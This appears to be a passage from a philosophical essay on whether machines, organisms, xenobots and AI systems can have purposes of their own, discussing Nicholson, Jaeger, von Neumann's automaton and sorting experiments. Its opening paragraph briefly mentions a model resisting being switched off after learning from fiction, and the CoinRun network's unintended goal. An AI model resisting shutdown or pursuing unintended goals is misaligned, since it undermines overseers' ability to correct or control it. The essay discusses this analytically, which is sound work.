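A language model's influences are harder to trace because so many people contributed to its training text. A novelist who wrote about a computer fighting for its life probably wanted to entertain readers, not to influence a chatbot decades later. The company that trained a model on the novel may not have considered the story's effect either. If the model then resists being switched off, nobody specified that behaviour, although people wrote the story, chose the data and ran the training. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that such stories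 influence models, so they had a model write new ones to produce the opposite effect. Some of what a later model learns from fiction is therefore intended.

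## Whether a machine could have purposes of its own

The CoinRun network ran to the right although nobody had intended it to, but that doesn't mean running to the right was its own purpose. Some philosophers and biologists think no machine has purposes of its own, however it acquired its behaviour.

### Nicholson on organisms and machines

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson accepts that organisms and machines both obey the laws of physics, use energy to do work, and have different parts that work together towards an end. But in *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013), he argues that a machine's purpose is extrinsic, because the machine serves its maker or user, while an organism's purpose is intrinsic, because the organism acts on its own behalf to maintain its own organisation.

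Nicholson borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which is good for the elephant. The pump in an air conditioner moves coolant, which helps the air conditioner work, but the ones who benefit in the end are the people in the room. He concludes that a machine as a whole has a function, whereas in an organism only the parts do.

Nicholson thinks we can't tell whose purpose something serves by watching what it does. In the eighteenth century, the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that seemed to eat grain and digest it. After his death, people who looked inside found that he had loaded the droppings beforehand. The duck shows that inferring mechanisms from behaviour is risky, but it doesn't settle the question of purpose, because a mechanical duck that really digested grain could still have served only to entertain an audience.

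Nicholson bases the difference in purpose on how organisms stay in existence. A thermostat is still a thermostat when it is switched off, but he says that organisms can't be switched off without losing their structure. This is too strong, because clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years, and some later grow into healthy children. It is true that an organism's own activity produced its structure and, in ordinary conditions, has to continue if the structure is to last. But even with this weaker claim, Nicholson still needs the organisational account's disputed premise that what a self-maintaining system maintains is its goal.

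### A hen and an engineered cell

Wild junglefowl hens lay roughly a dozen eggs a year, while farmers have bred hens that lay about 300. In a footnote, Nicholson says that people who breed or genetically modify organisms give them functions they wouldn't otherwise have. The farmer's purpose for the hen is extrinsic, but she still looks for food and runs from foxes. The farmer's purpose can even work against her, because making so many shells takes calcium from her bones, which then break easily. If his purposes were the only ones, it would be hard to explain why this is bad for her.

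Nicholson grants that if biologists built a cell from scratch, and it then maintained and regenerated itself, it would act on its own behalf despite its artificial origin. Nobody had done this when he wrote, though in 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic copy of a natural genome into an existing bacterial cell. If engineers did build a cell to clean the sea by feeding on spilled oil, it would serve their purpose, but it would also need the oil to stay alive.

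Something can therefore have a maker without serving only the maker's ends. Nicholson's concession also weakens any claim that machines could never have purposes of their own. If a robot produced and repaired its own parts as a cell does, then by his reasoning, it would have an intrinsic purpose too. He might then stop calling it a machine, but people would still have made it.

### Jaeger's three premises

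The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger makes a similar case about AI. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that AI "agents" are not agents, by which he means things that set and pursue their own goals. He relies on three premises:

1. Organisms make themselves, which allows them to set their own goals. Algorithms get their targets and their computing environment from somebody else.
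2. In organisms, nothing separates software from hardware. Computers keep the two as separate as possible.
3. Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined. Algorithms exist in a "small world", where every problem is already well defined.

Existing AI systems certainly don't build their own computers. The other part of the premise about self-making, that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, is less clear. Nobody gave the CoinRun network the goal of running to the right. Jaeger could reply that people supplied the game, the reward and the training procedure. But if that makes a goal external, then many of a child's goals are external too, since her genes, her language and much of her upbringing come from her parents.

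Jaeger also holds that an algorithm always acts on behalf of somebody. But a computer worm can keep spreading for years after its author has lost interest in it, when it no longer serves anybody's purpose. That doesn't give the worm a purpose of its own, but it shows that a machine without one isn't necessarily serving somebody else's.

He accepts that programs can simulate self-production but doubts any simulation could capture everything an organism can do. A more immediate problem is that a simulated cell repairs only a simulated membrane. The computer's power supply and processor wear out at the same rate whether the simulated cell lives or dies.

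The premise about hardware rests on a real feature of cells. Genes specify enzymes, and cells need enzymes to copy and read those genes. An enzyme must also fold into the right shape, which depends on the chemistry of the whole cell as well as on the genes. A cell's "software" thus helps make the "hardware" that reads it, whereas a chatbot doesn't make the processors it runs on.

Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, reply that organisms also have something like rewritable software. The pieces of a cut-up planarian flatworm normally regrow whatever is missing. A pattern of voltages across the worm's cells controls what they build. Researchers have altered this pattern so that the worm permanently regrows with two heads, although its genes are unchanged.

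The argument also compares an organism, which is a physical thing, with an algorithm, which is an abstract procedure. A fairer comparison would be with a running computer, which uses energy and wears out. The main remaining difference is that the computer doesn't make or repair itself, so the premise about hardware mostly repeats the premise about self-making. The hardware premise does add that someone can store, delete and reload a program without harming it. A program doesn't need to do anything to continue existing, so it lacks the kind of stake in its own activity that Hans Jonas saw in animals.

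Jaeger supports the premise about ill-defined problems by pointing out that even a bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins. But a bacterium responds only to what its receptors and other chemistry can detect, and evolution shaped these, so the bacterium did not work out for itself which chemicals matter.

An algorithm receives everything in a fixed format. A language model, for example, receives text as a series of numbers. But a question in a fixed format can still be ill-defined. "Should I forgive my brother?" has a definite spelling, but people have no agreed test for the right answer. What we see also reaches our brains in a restricted form, as nerve impulses, and this doesn't make our problems well defined.

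### Ability and ownership

Jaeger denies that algorithms have goals of their own, and he also forecasts what they will be able to do. He says they can't compete with people when a task calls for common sense, involves ambiguous information or requires a new way of framing the problem. He calls artificial superintelligence "an unrealistic myth".

Later systems bear on these forecasts. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Jaeger had already listed long mathematical proofs among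 the well-defined tasks at which algorithms do better than people, so the result doesn't contradict everything he wrote.

Checking a proof is well defined, but finding one that had eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years is harder to describe as rote calculation. It probably required new ways of representing the problem, which Jaeger says algorithms can't create. We can't tell from the result alone how many of these came from Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

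Jaeger's forecast about ambiguity has held up worse. He wrote that there are no double meanings for a purely formal system, but language models now explain puns and ask users what an unclear request means. If he answered that this is only mimicry, and no performance could count against his claim, then the claim would no longer be a forecast about what such systems can do.

The proof doesn't show that Claude had a goal of its own. Mathematicians wanted to settle the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude existed, and one of them chose to work on it with Claude. A system can be much better than its user at reaching the user's goal. If the organisational account is right, a bacterium has a purpose of its own even though it can't prove anything.

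### Von Neumann's answer to Kant's watch

Kant complained that one watch does not produce other watches by organising material from outside. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do this. His self-reproducing automaton has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies
- a copier, which duplicates any description
- a controller, which operates the other two in the right order
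- a description of the constructor, copier and controller

The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller from the description. It then has the copier duplicate the description, and attaches the duplicate to the new machine, which can now reproduce in the same way.

The automaton uses its description of itself in two ways. The constructor follows it as a set of instructions, and the copier reproduces it without following it. Without this separate copying step, the description would seem to need a complete description of itself inside it, which would need another inside that, and so on. Cells similarly use their genes to make proteins and copy those genes for their offspring. A change to the description passes to the next machine, so such machines could evolve by natural selection.

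A self-reproducing machine is a good answer to Kant's point that a watch doesn't make other watches, but it doesn't meet his condition that an organism's parts produce one another. The component that copies the machine's description doesn't repair the component that builds from it. A machine that can build anything from a description could presumably make its own spare parts, but it would also need to detect when a part was failing and replace it without stopping the whole machine.

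Actual machines are less like Kant's tree. Bongard and Levin cite 3D printers that make almost all of their own parts, but people still have to assemble RepRap, the best-known of these, and supply its motors and electronics.

### The case for blurring the boundary

Most of Bongard and Levin's reply to Nicholson is about whether machines have to be designed, predictable and easy to take apart. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, starts with random designs, scores them, and replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. Engineers have used this method to produce robots and jet engines, so we can no longer distinguish living things from machines by whether they evolved or were designed. But people wrote the scoring rule, and they use the engines. Nicholson himself doesn't think it matters much whether something's origin is natural or artificial, so this example doesn't challenge his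 main distinction.

Bongard and Levin also point to hybrids, such as brain tissue connected to electronic circuits, and argue that there is a continuum between life and machines. They are probably right that nobody can draw a sharp line, but the two ends of a continuum can still differ, as day and night do. They accept that some differences remain for now. The cells and organs of an animal pursue ends of their own, which sometimes conflict with those of the whole, as in cancer, while the parts of a robot rarely do this.

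The two sides also use the word "machine" differently. In Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin complains that many people who separate life from machines never say which machines they mean. Jaeger does, though, defining a machine as a mechanism with a purpose that an outside agent imposes on it. Bongard and Levin define a machine as a system that extends an agent's ability to change the world, and they include domesticated animals. By their definition, a farmer's hen is a machine, and she may also have purposes of her own. Whether a machine can have its own purposes therefore depends partly on the definition, but no definition can settle the factual question of whether people could build something that has them.

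In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots from soft materials with sensors that register damage. Such a robot would have to keep its body within safe limits, and could judge its actions partly by how they affected its condition. Man and Damasio thought this might give it a source of motivation similar to feelings.

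A robot that looks after itself doesn't necessarily do so for its own sake. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger before its battery runs out, but this serves its owner, who wants a clean floor. Being easy to damage isn't enough either, since a vase is fragile and has no purposes. Man and Damasio's robots would come closer to organisms if they also rebuilt the sensors and materials they depend on. A designer would still have given them the aim of maintaining themselves, but the engineered cell suggests that this wouldn't prevent the aim from becoming their own.

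### Cell clusters that assemble copies

In experiments, clusters of frog cells have reproduced in a way no known animal or plant does. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, took stem cells from frog embryos. Left together, about 3,000 of these cells form a ball and grow tiny beating hairs that make it swim. People often call such clusters xenobots, after the frog *Xenopus laevis*.

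Kriegman and colleagues put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could stick together and develop over five days into new swimming balls. The researchers then moved these offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells to see whether they would do the same.

They also used an evolutionary algorithm to look for better body shapes in a simulation. It often arrived at a C shape, which traps loose cells in its mouth. The researchers then made real clusters in that shape. The offspring were about one and a half times as wide as those of the balls, and replication continued for longer:

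| Parents | Trials | Generations of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Balls | 5 | One in four trials, two in the other |
| C shapes | 3 | Two, three and four (mould ended the shortest trial early) |

When the researchers left loose cells in a dish without parents, no offspring formed. This is good evidence that the parents' movement was necessary. But there were only eight trials with parents, and replication died out in the trials with ball-shaped parents because each generation was smaller than the last.

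The parents contributed very little besides movement. The loose cells were already alive, and frog cells of this kind form swimming balls whenever enough of them come together. The C-shaped parents had round offspring, so they didn't pass on the shape that made them better at replicating, and natural selection couldn't have improved it over the generations. The clusters don't feed. They live for 10 to 14 days on energy stored in the egg and then fall apart.

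There is little reason to think the clusters were trying to reproduce. In earlier experiments, similar clusters had pushed inert particles into piles in the same way, as a side effect of swimming. The researchers also provided the loose cells and the fresh dishes, and Douglas Blackiston acknowledged to EMBS, an engineering society, that the team had set up the conditions artificially. In this respect the clusters are more like von Neumann's automaton, which also needs a supply of parts, than like a tree, which turns air and water into its own substance.

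Xenobot researchers disagree about what a xenobot is. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" as non-technical, and Levin describes a xenobot as a proto-organism. Kriegman treats it as a robot and stresses that making one took careful planning and design. Both descriptions can be true of the same cluster of cells, because people shaped the whole while its cells still maintain themselves.

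### Unprogrammed regularities in sorting

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for unexpected abilities in something much simpler. A sorting algorithm puts a list of numbers in order, usually under the control of one central procedure. Zhang and colleagues instead let each number in a row of 100 move itself by one of three rules:

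- **Bubble.** Swap with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
- **Insertion.** Swap with a larger neighbour on the left, but only once everything to the left is in order.
- **Selection.** Aim for a particular place, starting with the far left, and swap with the number there if it is larger. Otherwise, aim one place further right.

All three rules sorted the row. Zhang and colleagues then "froze" some of the numbers so that they couldn't start a swap. With one frozen number that others could still move, the bubble rule produced a perfectly sorted row in all 100 runs.

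Zhang and colleagues also reported that rows seemed to backtrack, becoming less sorted for a while before they improved. They call this "delayed gratification" and measure it by subtracting the fall from the later rise and dividing by the fall. If sortedness drops by 4 points and then rises by 5, the result is 0.25. For the bubble rule, the average rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. Insertion showed a similar but smaller trend, and selection showed no clear one. They interpret this as finding a way round obstacles, although the rules include no check on whether the row is improving.

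The apparent backtracking depends on how they measure sortedness, which is by comparing each number with the one before it. A row of four shows what can happen under the bubble rule:

| Row | Neighbouring pairs in order | Pairs in the wrong order, at any distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 |

Under the bubble and insertion rules, each swap exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order, so it reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs in the whole row by exactly one, however many numbers are frozen. The first swap seems to be a step backwards only if we compare just neighbours. Neither rule ever backtracks when we count every pair, so the trend is poor evidence that the row gives up an immediate gain for a later one.

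Zhang and colleagues also mixed the rules, giving each number one of two at random, so that about half the numbers started next to one of the same type. Surprisingly, numbers with the same rule gathered together during sorting, although no rule refers to any other number's type. As a control, the researchers gave two labels to numbers that all followed the same rule.

| Mixture | Peak share next to their own type | Peak share in the control |
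|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 72% | 65% |
| Bubble and insertion | 65% | 61% |
| Selection and insertion | 69% | 57% |

When every number was different, the clusters broke up by the end, because each number had only one correct place. When the row contained ten copies each of the numbers 1 to 10, clusters could last. At the end, 65% to 70% of the numbers in mixtures that included selection were next to their own type.

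Zhang and colleagues suggest that the clusters form because the rules sort at different speeds. A row that uses only the selection rule needs about 1,100 swaps, compared with about 2,450 for bubble and 2,480 for insertion. Numbers that follow the selection rule therefore tend to get into place earlier and end up near one another. Runners of similar speed bunch together in a marathon for much the same reason, whether or not they intend to. The bubble and insertion rules are about equally fast, and in a mixture of the two, the clusters didn't last even when the numbers repeated.

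The experiment shows that a simple program can have regular effects that its author neither wrote nor expected, but not that clustering is a goal, even in the broad sense. To test that, someone would have to scatter a cluster halfway through a run and see whether it re-formed, and whether it did so from varied starting points.

### Proposals for life-inspired machines

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, argue that AI researchers should learn from living things in general, and not only from brains. They recommend five principles:

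- Give the parts some ability to solve problems at every scale, as cells and organs have.
- Let the system grow by assembling active parts.
- Have it keep rebuilding its abilities.
- Use the physics of its body to do some of the work.
- Let signals pass throughout the system, so that large-scale goals can guide the parts.

A tadpole with an eye grafted onto its tail can still use that eye to learn, even though it connects to the spinal cord instead of the brain. Few machines could adapt in this way to a camera plugged into the wrong socket.

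Machines built on these principles might be much more adaptable, but they wouldn't necessarily have purposes of their own. Pezzulo and Levin use "goal" to mean a preferred state that a system moves towards, so a thermostat has a small one. Rebuilding is the principle most relevant to intrinsic purpose, especially if the machine also rebuilt its physical parts, which would bring it closer to closure of constraints. For now these are proposals. Pezzulo and Levin disclose that a company interested in bio-inspired AI sponsors research in Levin's laboratory.

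*Wetware network-based AI* proposes building AI from chemical systems and treats xenobots as a parallel, biological route to autonomy. Jaeger might welcome this, because he predicts that if artificial general intelligence ever appears, it will come from a biological laboratory. But if living cells supply the autonomy, success would provide little evidence about whether a machine without such cells could have purposes of its own.

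### What the machine analogy implies

Comparing organisms to machines works well for studying their parts. A heart valve serves the whole animal, and we can learn how it works by asking what it does for blood flow. Nicholson rejects the comparison for whole organisms but explains why it works for organs. An organ depends on the rest of the body for its production and repair, and serves the body's ends, much as a machine depends on people and serves theirs. The method is less useful for an early embryo, whose parts have not yet taken on separate jobs.

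The analogy with machines doesn't show that organisms had a designer. The biochemist Michael Behe, who defends intelligent design, argues that cells contain molecular machines that could not have evolved. He compares them to a mousetrap, which catches nothing without its spring. Biologists call some groups of proteins "machines" because they have coordinated moving parts, without implying that somebody made them. And a part that is indispensable now may not always have been. Early air-breathing fish could also use their gills, but many of their descendants would die without lungs.

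A mousetrap has the purpose its maker gave it, until someone finds another use for it. An organism's materials need not have one fixed purpose. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out that cells with the same frog genome can develop into a tadpole in one setting and a xenobot in another.

We also shouldn't infer that an organism's parts are fixed in advance and unable to remake one another. In the 1940s, experimenters raised newt embryos with different numbers of chromosome sets, which changed the size of their cells. The kidney duct stayed about the same size in all of the newts, but a cross-section of it contained five to eight cells in those with one set of chromosomes, three to five in those with two, and one to three very large cells in those with five. A watch built with wheels several times too large wouldn't adjust by using fewer of them.
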